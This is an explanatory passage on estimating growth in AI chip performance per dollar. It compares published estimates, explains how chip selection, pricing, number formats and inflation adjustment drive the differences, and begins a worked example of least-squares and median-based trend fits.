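# Estimating trends in AI hardware price-performance when the trend changes

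## What a price-performance trend is and what makes it hard to estimate

Price-performance is the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. For the chips that train and run AI systems, analysts usually express it as peak operations per second per dollar. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and some are more specialised designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The trend is the rate at which this ratio grows. As it grows, a fixed budget buys more computing.

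Performance per dollar can rise because chips get cheaper or because they get faster. Both happened with Intel's processors. Their consumer prices fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013 while their performance improved by 29% a year, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). AI chips have gone up in price instead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 datacenter chips released between 2007 and 2025 by NVIDIA, the dominant maker. Their release prices rose by 14.8% a year, but their performance in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 62.3% a year, so performance per dollar still grew by about 41% a year.

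### Peak speed and number formats

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's peak is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. Makers print this peak on the specification sheet, but real programs run slower. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports that training runs reach roughly 20% to 70% of peak. NVIDIA also calculates its peaks at a "boost" clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time. Del Sozzo and colleagues still use peaks because no benchmark covers chips from the whole period.

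If every chip delivers the same share of its peak performance, using peak figures doesn't change the estimated growth rate. If that share changes over time, peak figures misstate the growth in delivered computing. For example, if the share fell from 40% to 30% over five years, growth of 49% a year in the peak figures would correspond to growth of about 41% a year in delivered computing.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits each number takes up. FP32, or 32-bit floating point, represents numbers to about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). FP16 uses half the bits and keeps about three significant digits. INT8, an 8-bit integer format, can distinguish only 256 values. Many AI workloads work well enough at lower precision, and developers have moved towards shorter formats as chipmakers built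 hardware for them. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. Since 2017, NVIDIA has also put tensor cores on its chips. These units specialise in multiplying blocks of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does.

NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, shows how much the format matters. Epoch AI lists it at $15,000, with a different peak for each format:

| Format | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Billion operations per second per dollar |
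|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 19 | 1.3 |
| FP16, without tensor cores | 78 | 5.2 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 310 | 21 |
| INT8 | 620 | 41 |

The price-performance of this chip, at a single price, varies by a factor of more than thirty. An analyst who uses FP32 performance for old chips and INT8 performance for new ones will record a large increase that comes mostly from the change of format. Published series therefore either hold the format fixed or adjust for the number of bits.

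### Why the line goes through the logarithm

When price-performance P grows by a constant percentage a year, a plot of P against time curves upward, but its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln P = a + b × t

Here t is time in years, a sets the level and b is the slope. Fitting this line to data is a log-linear fit.

A second reason to use logarithms is that errors in prices and speeds are proportional to the values themselves, and the newest chips have by far the largest values. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 at its 2016 launch price. On an ordinary scale, a 20% error in the GB300's value is about seven times as large as the P100's entire value, so a few recent chips would determine the fit. On a log scale, the same percentage error shifts either chip's value by the same distance.

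The literature reports growth in several units, all of which follow from the slope b:

- annual growth = e^b − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 / b, or 0.693 / b
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year = b / ln 10, or b / 2.303

If price-performance grows 49% a year, then b = ln 1.49 = 0.399. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.7 years. Price-performance gains 0.399 / 2.303 = 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, so it grows tenfold in a little under six years.

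A doubling time is the reciprocal of the number of doublings per year, so the same change in doubling time can mean different changes in growth. Lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 to 2 years lowers annual growth from 59% to 41%, but lengthening it from 3 to 3.5 years lowers growth only from 26% to 22%.

The 49% in the example is the current headline figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. It is the annual growth in AI chip performance per dollar since 2023, after inflation. Price-performance was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

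### Who uses the rate, and what an error costs

Anyone who forecasts AI training computation from budgets needs to know hardware price-performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which estimates when AI might become transformative, combines investment with price-performance to get the computing available in each year. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) has scenarios that differ in how long the price-performance trend continues.

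Other papers instead use the hardware trend to estimate growth in investment. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.4-fold annual growth in hardware price-performance, which gives 3.57-fold annual growth in investment. Any overestimate of the hardware trend therefore leads to an underestimate of investment growth.

The rate can also serve as a yardstick. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that the hardware capacity behind experiments on new algorithms grew 2.14-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 2.76. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper computing could not be the whole explanation. Put 1.49 in place of 1.3 and the yardstick falls inside the interval. (The 1.49 covers only the years since 2023, so the swap is illustrative. The paper's other measure,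 total operations, grew 2.53-fold a year and would still clear the bar comfortably.)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 1.35. Three papers from mid-2025 therefore used 1.3, 1.35 and 1.4, all drawing at least partly on work that Epoch AI had published at different dates. Over ten years, an annual factor of 1.3 compounds to 14, 1.4 to 29 and 1.49 to 54. If the fitted slope is off by d, the forecast after T years is off by a factor of e^(d × T). An error in the level matters less, because a forecast that starts 20% too high stays 20% too high.

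Older estimates disagreed by much more than this. Those reviewed in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) ranged from about 6 years for a tenfold gain to about 15, or from 47% growth a year down to 17%.

### Few chips, far apart

The trend is hard to estimate partly because there are so few chips. That 2022 analysis covered 470 GPUs, but only 26 were models commonly used for machine learning. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database now lists more than 180 AI chips, but many of its columns are empty.

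Prices are the worst gap in the data. NVIDIA typically announces no official retail price for its top datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, including bulk discounts that list prices leave out. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion", and they could find one for only 68 of their 102 chips. Epoch AI fills in prices from news coverage and price archives. A price that is 20% too high lowers a chip's log price-performance by 0.18, which is a little under half a year of progress at 49% annual growth.

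Price-performance also varies widely between products on sale at the same time. Epoch AI's figures for the second quarter of 2025 can be compared with an H100, NVIDIA's main chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price. NVIDIA's H20 has 0.32 times the H100's price-performance, the GB300 2.30 times and Google's TPU v6e 5.80 times. The highest is 18 times the lowest, a gap equal to about seven years of growth at 49% a year. Some of the spread has little to do with engineering. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly to satisfy US export rules, and the TPU's price is roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without a chip designer's profit added.

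With this much scatter, careless choices of chips can give very different growth rates. A line from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025 gives 49% a year, which agrees with the headline figure. Lines from the P100 to two chips that reached buyers in 2024 give about 22% a year for the H20 and 76% for the TPU v6e.

Data on more chips would help less than one might hope, because chips come out in generations that share much of their design. Ten chips from one generation are much weaker evidence about the trend than ten chips from ten generations. NVIDIA released its Ampere generation in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, a pace of about five generations per decade.

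### Outliers, level jumps and slope changes

An outlier is a data point far from the pattern of the others, because of an error or unusual circumstances. In its 2022 data, Epoch AI noticed 20 GPUs whose 16-bit speed was about one-sixtieth of their 32-bit speed, although every other GPU was at least as fast in 16-bit. The analysts suspected errors and dropped those 16-bit figures.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind the series. In a level jump, the series moves up or down at once and then grows at the old rate. In a slope change, the growth rate itself is different from then on. Here is an invented series that doubles every two years, followed by three altered versions of it:

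| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Outlier in year 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Level jump in year 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Slope change after year 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |

In year 8 all three altered series stand at 32, twice what the old trend predicts, and an analyst with data only up to that year cannot tell them apart. By year 10 the series with the outlier is back on the old trend. The series with the level jump still grows 41% a year, but at twice the level the old trend predicts, and the series with the slope change grows 100% a year.

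Real chips scatter around the trend. Suppose they scatter by a factor of two on either side, which is modest compared with the gap between an H20 and a TPU v6e. A value of 64 in year 10 could then come from a typical chip after a level jump, a very good chip on the old line, or a poor chip after a slope change. A slope change becomes easier to detect over time, because the new line moves away from the old one by another factor of two every two years. After a level jump, the gap stays the same size, so only an average over several chips can establish that the jump happened.

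Statisticians know this problem from other fields. The university course notes *What is this all about?* describe outliers and level jumps with a single formula, in which a shock of size w has an effect of w × δ^k after k further observations. The shock is an outlier if δ = 0, a level jump if δ = 1, and a disturbance that fades if δ is in between. At k = 0 the effect is w for any δ, so the kind of shock cannot be identified from the first affected observation. According to *Chapter 8* of the IMSL software manual, an established algorithm by Chen and Liu (1993) cannot classify an outlier that is the last observation.

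Official statisticians met the same difficulty in March 2020, when the pandemic began to affect Europe's economic data. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) recommended treating the crisis months as outliers, at least at first, and relabelling them as a level jump if later observations supported it. But waiting for later observations can mean missing a brief, real change. Fearnhead and Rigaill's *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) showed that a method which resists outliers by limiting the influence of each point also imposes a minimum length on the segments it can find. It tends to label the points in a shorter segment as outliers, even when the segment is real.

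The Blackwell surge is an example. A flat stretch followed by a doubling could be a one-time jump, after which growth returns to its older, slower rate, or it could be the start of a faster trend. It could also be steady growth that arrives one generation at a time, in which case there has been no break in the trend. Quarterly sales figures add data points every three months, but most of them describe the same few chips, so distinguishing between these explanations requires data from later generations.

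## Building the series: chips, prices and number formats

Published estimates of growth in price-performance range from about 15% to 49% a year. All of them come from fitting an exponential trend, so the fitting explains little of that range. They differ in the years covered, the chips included, the price assigned to each chip, the number format in which speed is measured and the adjustment for inflation.

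### Four studies

AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, published the oldest of the four studies compared here, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). It has two main series. For the first, the analysts collected release prices and tracked the lowest price per FLOPS of any GPU released so far. For the second, they scraped 38,138 street prices of 352 GPUs from the website Passmark, removed the cheapest 5% in every ten-day window and took the cheapest of the rest. In FP32, the price per FLOPS fell by about 17% a year in the release series and 13% in the street series.

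In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs. After removing duplicates, it had 470 GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021 by NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. It fitted one line to all of them, one to the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, and one to the 26 that AI researchers commonly used.

The current studies are narrower. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 68 NVIDIA datacenter chips for which they had release prices, and did not adjust those prices for inflation. Epoch AI's 2026 series covers 24 chips from several designers and weights them by sales.

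The table shows every result converted to growth in performance per dollar. The intervals are 95% for Epoch AI's 2022 study and 90% for its 2026 series.

| Series | Chips and years | Price | Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, release | Cheapest so far, 2007–2020 | Release, inflation-adjusted | FP32 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| AI Impacts, street | Near-cheapest on sale, 2011–2020 | Street, inflation-adjusted | FP32 | 15% | 5.1 years |
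| Epoch AI 2022, all | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | From two older datasets | FP32 | 33% (29–36%) | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI 2022, top | Best of each month, 57 GPUs | Same | FP32 | 26% (22–31%) | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI 2022, AI | 26 GPUs used in AI research | Same | FP32 | 40% (25–57%) | 2.07 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | Release, nominal | FP16, with tensor cores | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
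| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | Same | FP32, with tensor cores | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI 2026 | 24 chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price or procurement cost, inflation-adjusted | Operations × bits | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years |

A fall in price has to be converted before it can be compared with a rise in performance per dollar, because the same change is a different percentage in each measure. If the price of a given level of performance falls by 17%, a dollar buys 1 / 0.83 = 1.20 times as much performance, a 20% rise. Similarly, a 30% rise in performance per dollar is a 23% fall in price.

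It's easy to confuse the rise in performance per dollar with the fall in the price of performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Baily and colleagues in which the price per trillion operations a second fell by about 24% a year. In the same study, GPU performance rose 23% a year and GPU prices fell 1%, which implies a 24% rise in performance per dollar but only about a 20% fall in the price of performance. The 24% therefore looks like the rise in performance per dollar, mislabelled as a fall in price, but this is only a suspicion because average rates don't have to combine exactly.

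### Which chips

In Epoch AI's 2022 data, price-performance improved by 40% a year for the GPUs that AI researchers used and by 33% a year for GPUs in general. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggested that it could reflect which GPUs researchers chose rather than any difference in engineering progress. The older GPUs in the AI group had middling price-performance for their time, while the newer ones were among the best on the market. If AI labs got better at choosing GPUs, or richer, the trend for the GPUs they used would be steeper than the trend for the hardware itself. Epoch AI therefore preferred the all-GPU estimate.

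Selecting chips because AI developers used them is a reasonable way to describe what hardware developers had, but the resulting slope mixes technical progress with changes in developers' tastes and budgets. Our World in Data includes GPUs used to train models with over a billion parameters, plus those designed for machine learning. Epoch AI's hardware database also includes chips that big cloud companies rent out for machine learning.

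The mix of products can also change over time. The earliest entries in Epoch AI's list of chip speeds are gaming cards, the GeForce GTX 280 of 2008 and GTX 580 of 2010, while nearly everything from 2023 onwards is datacenter hardware. Gaming cards are much cheaper for their speed. Not counting tensor cores, the RTX 4090 has a higher FP32 peak than the H100, at a small fraction of the price. A series that begins with gaming cards and ends with datacenter chips will therefore show slower growth in price-performance than buyers in either market saw.

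Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the drift by keeping to one company's datacenter line. They object that Epoch AI's analyses from 2023 and 2024 gave rarely used devices as much weight as the dominant ones. The drawback is that progress by Google, Amazon or AMD can't affect their estimate.

They also fitted a line to 18 top chips, one per year, chosen by speed. Performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly in this group than in the full set, because the top chips' prices rose faster (22.7% a year, against 14.8% for all chips). The top chips are the right sample for estimating what the frontier costs, but not for finding the cheapest way to get a given amount of computing.

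Missing prices also affect which chips enter the series. In 2022, Epoch AI had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but could use only the 470 that also had prices, and those tended to be faster models. Speed grew at about the same rate in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show whether the unrecorded prices followed the same trend as the recorded ones.

Weighting by sales deals with the rarely used devices more directly. For each quarter, Epoch AI's 2026 series divides the total performance sold by the total dollars spent:

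price-performance = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

This equals the average price-performance of the chips, weighted by each chip's share of spending. A wrong price for a chip that accounts for little spending hardly affects the average, and a chip that was never sold has no effect.

A sales-weighted series can change even when no chip has, though. Suppose one chip offers 1 unit of performance per dollar and another offers 2, and buyers move from the first to the second over a year. The series doubles, even if both chips were on sale throughout. Trade policy caused a small part of the measured growth in a similar way. The H20, NVIDIA's export chip, accounted for 10% of spending in late 2024 and had disappeared from the data a year later. Without it, the average for late 2024 would have been about 9% higher and the later rise correspondingly smaller.

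### The running best

A running best is the highest price-performance of any chip released so far. It is a natural measure because a sensible buyer cares about the best deal on offer rather than the average of everything ever sold. AI Impacts used the equivalent for its release prices, a running minimum of price per unit of speed.

The trouble is that it is one-sided. By construction it never goes down, so errors that make a chip look too good stay in it, and errors that make a chip look too bad mostly drop out. Take an invented series that doubles every two years, in which the analyst records one chip at a quarter of its true price:

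| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price-performance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| As recorded | 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Running best | 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The bad price makes the running best jump in year 4 and then stay flat until the real chips catch up in year 8. If the analyst had instead recorded a price four times too high, the running best would have been too low in year 4 and right again by year 6. With several chips a year, nobody would have noticed that error.

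Recording a chip's price too low by a factor of f distorts the running best for log₂ f doubling times. At the rate AI Impacts found for release prices, recording a chip at half its true price would distort almost four years of data. Such errors are worst near the end of the series, where they look like stagnation.

AI Impacts had a plateau like this. When it published in 2020, its lowest release price, about $0.03 per billion operations a second, dated from 2017. It pointed out a similar flat stretch between 2009 and 2011, and offered $20 on a popular Facebook group to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU, but nobody claimed the money. That's decent evidence that it hadn't missed a cheaper GPU since 2017, but the search didn't test whether the 2017 price was itself correct.

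A running best also depends on how many chips the analyst has found. The best of fifty chips will usually beat the best of five, even if both groups come from the same market. Where the early data are sparse, the series starts too low and climbs too steeply as coverage improves. AI Impacts saw a steep improvement before late 2007, attributed it to missing data and left the first point out of the fit.

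Few chips ever hold the price-performance record, so even a long series of running bests contains little information. AI Impacts sampled the running best every ten days, which yielded hundreds of values, but most repeated the one before. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI criticised AI Impacts' steepest estimate, the one for tensor cores, for being based on nine data points.

AI Impacts used a percentile filter for street prices, removing the cheapest 5% in each ten-day window. The raw prices contained brief dips when a seller offered one or a few GPUs very cheaply, and such offers are irrelevant to what a company pays for thousands of chips. The filter removes most of them, and because each window is calculated separately, any that remain affect the series for ten days rather than for years.

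The filter needs a lot of data. Passmark supplied about 120 prices per ten-day window on average, so the 5% rule removed around six of them. With 20 prices it would remove one, and with ten it would remove none. It also fails if more than 5% of the prices in a window are wrong in the same direction. The filter doesn't work for a list of 68 launch prices spread over 18 years, so the analyst has to check the record-setting chips by hand.

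### Which price

AI Impacts is the only one of the four studies that measured the same kind of hardware at both release and street prices. Its estimates were 17% a year for release prices and 13% for street prices, and part of that gap comes from the different dates the two series cover. When AI Impacts limited the release-price series to 2011–2019, the time for a tenfold improvement rose from 12.5 years to about 13.5, compared with 17 years for street prices.

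They checked the beginning of the street series and found that in early 2011 the best street price was already somewhat lower than the best release price. Older GPUs had become cheaper after launch, which release prices can't capture. The street series thus had a better starting point and less room to improve. AI Impacts judged street prices to be closer to what people paid, and preferred the slower rate. (The rise in GPU prices during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 was not responsible, since ending the series in 2016 gave about 13% as well.)

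Passmark's street-price records do not include quantities. A second dataset had 319,147 street prices for 284 GPUs, but some were plainly wrong, perhaps because price-comparison sites had included untrustworthy merchants. AI Impacts therefore used it only as a check.

Top datacenter chips have no such retail market, so Epoch AI's 2026 series uses estimated purchase prices. For NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei chips, the analysts based these estimates on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. When they had only a range, they took the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a log scale. For a range of $20,000 to $45,000, that gives $30,000, compared with an ordinary midpoint of $32,500.

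The series gives most chips a single price for their whole sales life. The exceptions are the H100 and the closely related H200, priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Those cuts alone improved price-performance by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation. If other chips also got cheaper with age, the series omits that improvement while they are on sale and then overstates the jump when a new generation replaces them.

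The price may also cover more than the chip. On an older page, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete NVIDIA server with eight GPUs by eight, so the price per GPU included a share of the rest of the server and the connections between chips. Including these extras doesn't change the growth rate of price-performance if they stay a constant share of the total, but lowers it if their share grows.

Until recently, Google and Amazon did not sell their AI chips, so Epoch AI prices them at procurement cost, while its NVIDIA prices include a large profit margin. These prices are consistent from the buyer's side, since each is the cost to the chip's first owner. But when spending shifts from NVIDIA to Google, measured price-performance rises partly because the prices no longer include that margin.

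This affects the slope more than one would expect from chips that accounted for only about 7% of 2025 spending in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2. Refitting the line to the published quarterly figures reproduces the 49%. Leaving out those two chips lowers it to about 40%, and keeping them at double the price, as a crude allowance for a designer's margin, gives about 44%. Neither calculation adjusts for Google's other chips, which Epoch AI groups with several other makers' products.

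Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Once the series includes those sales at market prices, it will have two prices for the same chip. This could cause a break in the series, with average price-performance dropping even though no hardware got worse.

### Which number format

The choice of number format can matter more than all the other choices combined. Epoch AI's data on the P100 and GB300 make a good test because only the measure of speed changes from row to row. The price ratio stays fixed, with the GB300 costing about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price after inflation. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

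| Measure of speed | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6-fold | 5% a year |
| FP16, with tensor cores if the chip has them | 19 | 2,500 | 130-fold | 42% a year |
| Epoch AI's 2026 measure (operations × bits) | – | – | 200-fold | 49% a year |

A line through two chips is a poor estimate of a trend, but the range from 5% to 49% is real. NVIDIA spent most of its effort on tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits. Performance in plain FP32, which Our World in Data uses for consistency, leaves out nearly all of the resulting improvement.

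**The tensor-core splice.** To get a long FP16 series, an analyst has to join speeds for different number formats and types of core. Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for chips before 2016, because those chips could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software. From 2016 they use the FP16 speed of the ordinary cores, and from 2017 the speed of the tensor cores wherever a chip has them.

Epoch AI's list of chip speeds gives an idea of how much a series can jump where it switches number formats. NVIDIA's M40, from late 2015, performs 6.8 trillion operations a second in FP32. The V100, released 19 months later in mid-2017, performs 120 trillion on its tensor cores, an 18-fold rise. In FP32 the V100 performs 16 trillion, which is 2.4 times the M40's speed. The remaining factor of 7.5 comes from counting tensor-core operations instead of FP32 ones.

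The 32-bit series also has a break in 2020, where it joins two number formats. The A100's tensor cores accept a format called TF32, which is labelled 32-bit but keeps only 19 bits. The A100 does about 160 trillion operations a second in TF32 and 19 trillion in ordinary FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues count both as FP32.

An upward jump in the middle of a series makes the fitted line steeper. If evenly spaced points over 18 years grow 19% a year, with a single 7.5-fold jump halfway, least squares gives a growth rate of about 41% a year, close to the FP16 figure that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. This shows that the splice is large enough to matter, but it doesn't establish 19% as the true rate for real chips, which bunch in certain years and whose prices also moved.

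Whether to splice depends on the purpose. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that ordinary cores and tensor cores compete for the same space on a chip, so treating them separately ignores the progress NVIDIA made by trading ordinary cores for tensor cores. That seems right for a history of what AI developers got.

In its earlier work, Epoch AI separated growth within a number format from the gains of switching formats. Its *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) reports that the speed of 47 chips doubled every 2.3 years within a format, and that switching from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gave a further tenfold gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that FP16 performance per dollar grew 41% a year, where Epoch AI had 30%. For a forecast, it is safer to extrapolate growth within a format and state any expected jump as a separate assumption, because extrapolating the spliced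 line assumes that inventions as large as the tensor core will keep arriving at the same rate.

**Adjusting for bits.** Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids choosing one number format by multiplying a chip's peak speed in a format by the format's number of bits, a measure that US export rules call Total Processing Performance. This works well for the A100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, 310 trillion and 620 trillion operations per second, which both come to about 5,000 trillion bit-operations per second. But the measure doesn't correct for tensor cores, and the A100's ordinary FP32 speed, which doesn't use them, comes to only about 600 trillion.

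The adjustment also assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, which is not true of NVIDIA's latest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300, from the same generation as the GB300, runs 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Its bit-adjusted score is therefore over 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8 or 16.

Epoch AI's 200-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 is consistent with using the GB300's 4-bit speed, since the 16-bit speeds give only about a 130-fold gain. In Epoch AI's list of chip speeds, the GB300's generation is no faster at 16 bits than the GB200. So the GB300's lead of about a third over the GB200 in price-performance probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Counting the GB300 at two-thirds of its listed value, to roughly reflect its 16-bit speed, lowers the growth since 2023 from 49% to about 40%. Dropping the TPU v6e and Trainium2 has an equally large effect. The higher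 figure is appropriate for developers who can run models in 4 bits, and the lower one for those who can't.

**Sparsity.** Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero, which doubles peak performance if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Older chips lack this feature, so counting it steepens the trend. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, counting it raises growth in FP16 performance per dollar from 41% to 50%.

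NVIDIA's own numbers combine all of these. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, or about 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for a 4-bit format with sparsity. Dividing by two for sparsity and by four for the shorter format leaves about 84% a year, which still includes the gain from tensor cores and isn't adjusted for price.

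### Which dollars

Of the four choices, inflation makes the smallest difference. Adjusting for it raises the estimated growth rate because older chips' prices are scaled up, which makes them look like worse value. Epoch AI's 2026 series grows 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. If inflation were 2.5% a year, the nominal 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found would become 44%.

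To adjust for inflation, AI Impacts and Epoch AI's 2026 series use consumer prices, which measure what a dollar is worth in general. Epoch AI's older page used a producer price index for the data industry. If an index of that kind falls because computing gets cheaper, dividing prices by it removes some of the progress the analyst is trying to measure.

Someone forecasting from budgets in nominal dollars needs the nominal rate, because using the inflation-adjusted rate would count inflation as extra computing.

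### How Epoch AI's headline moved from 30% to 49%

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) set out Epoch AI's earlier estimate in October 2024. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it repeated that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. Its dashboard now gives 49%. A quick reader might conclude that progress has sped up by more than half.

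But almost everything about the measurement changed between the older method and the current one. The older method compared leading chips at release, included server costs, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. The current one averages over all chips sold in a quarter, uses chip prices, and adjusts for inflation with a consumer price index. It also adjusts for the bit width of the number format, includes Google's and Amazon's chips at cost, and starts in 2023.

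The later start doesn't explain the rise, because the line from the P100 to the GB300 starts in 2016 and also gives 49% a year by the new measure of speed. The end date matters much more. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, so if the analysts had applied the new method then, the headline growth rate would have fallen.

Two of the other changes are large enough to account for the revision. Dropping the TPU v6e and Trainium2 lowers the fitted growth since 2023 from 49% to about 40%, and so does counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed. Making both changes lowers it to about 30%.

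The match with the old headline figure is partly luck, because this calculation still uses the new weighting, prices and dates. Neither 30% nor 49% is the single right answer, since Google does get computing at cost and some developers do use 4-bit formats. But the revision by itself is weak evidence that hardware progress has accelerated, and a chart joining the old and new headline figures would contain a break caused by the analysts' changes in method.

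Epoch AI's analysts were more careful with the start of their 2022 series, where the data could have caused a similar break. The merged data went back before 2006, and the analysts thought the early points looked wrong on the graph. Of the 15 pre-2006 GPUs they listed, only one had a published speed, so the origin of the other numbers was unclear. The tools that let programmers use GPUs for anything other than graphics also didn't exist yet. The analysts dropped the early data and printed the arguments for and against doing so.

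### Cleaning and documenting a series

The mistakes in these datasets suggest a routine.

1. Write down what the estimate is for, and fix the rule for including chips before fitting anything. "The cheapest computing a large buyer could get" and "what the average dollar bought" call for different series.
2. Keep one row per design. Epoch AI's list of chip speeds has ten rows for versions of the V100, most of them almost identical, and an unweighted fit would count that chip ten times.
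3. Record each price with its date, its source and its type: release, street, estimated purchase or procurement cost. Where the source gives a range, keep both ends.
4. Give every number format its own column, with tensor cores separate from ordinary cores and sparsity left out. Then check that each column holds one thing. In Epoch AI's list, the FP16 entry for the H100 is its ordinary speed, 130 trillion operations a second, while the entry for the B200 is its tensor-core speed, 2,200 trillion. An analyst who trusted the column would find a 17-fold improvement in 18 months. On tensor cores it was 2.2-fold.
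5. Look for impossible ratios between formats, which is how Epoch AI caught the suspect 16-bit speeds in its 2022 data. Go back to the specification sheet before deleting anything, and keep the deleted value with the reason.
6. If the series is a running best, verify every chip that sets a record. There are few of them, and each one fixes the series until the next.
7. Store nominal prices and adjust for inflation in a separate column, so that others can use a different index.
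8. Mark the date and the size of every change of format, price type or coverage. Anyone who later tests the series for a structural break will need that list, since some of the breaks they find will be on it.
9. Refit with the doubtful choices made the other way, and publish those results beside the main one.
10. Report the growth rate and the doubling or tenfold time together, and check that they agree. One of AI Impacts' figures pairs a price fall of 14% a year with a tenfold improvement in about 8 years. At 14% a year it would take about 15.

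## Fitting one line: least squares and the median-based estimators

Least squares is the standard way to fit a log-linear trend, and it works well unless one of the prices is badly wrong. Least absolute deviations, the Theil–Sen estimator and the repeated median are less affected by such an error. All four can be calculated by hand for a short series.

Five hypothetical chips are released a year apart, and their price-performance doubles every two years. An analyst mistakenly enters the last chip's price as one-sixteenth of the true price, which adds four doublings to its recorded price-performance.

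| Year t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True log₂ price-performance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| As recorded, y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

With base-2 logarithms, the slope b is in doublings per year. The doubling time is 1 / b and annual growth is 2^b − 1, so the true slope of 0.5 means growth of 41% a year.

### The four estimators

**Least squares** picks the line y = a + b × t with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Writing t̄ and ȳ for the averages of the dates and values, the solution is

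b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b × t̄

Here t̄ is 2 and ȳ is 1.8. The numerator is 13 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 1.3 doublings a year and the intercept is −0.8. This slope means growth of 146% a year and a doubling time of about nine months instead of two years.

**Least absolute deviations** minimises the sum of the unsquared distances, Σ |yᵢ − a − b × tᵢ|. No formula gives the best line directly, but at least one of the best lines passes through two of the data points. For a short series, one can therefore draw a line through every pair of points, add up the distances for each line and keep the one with the smallest total. The line through the first four chips misses only the fifth, by 4. Any line through the fifth chip and one of the others misses the remaining three by at least 5.3 in total. Least absolute deviations therefore gives the correct slope of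 0.5, with an intercept of 0.

**Theil–Sen** starts from the slope between each pair of chips,

sᵢⱼ = (yⱼ − yᵢ) / (tⱼ − tᵢ)

and takes the median of all n(n − 1)/2 of them.

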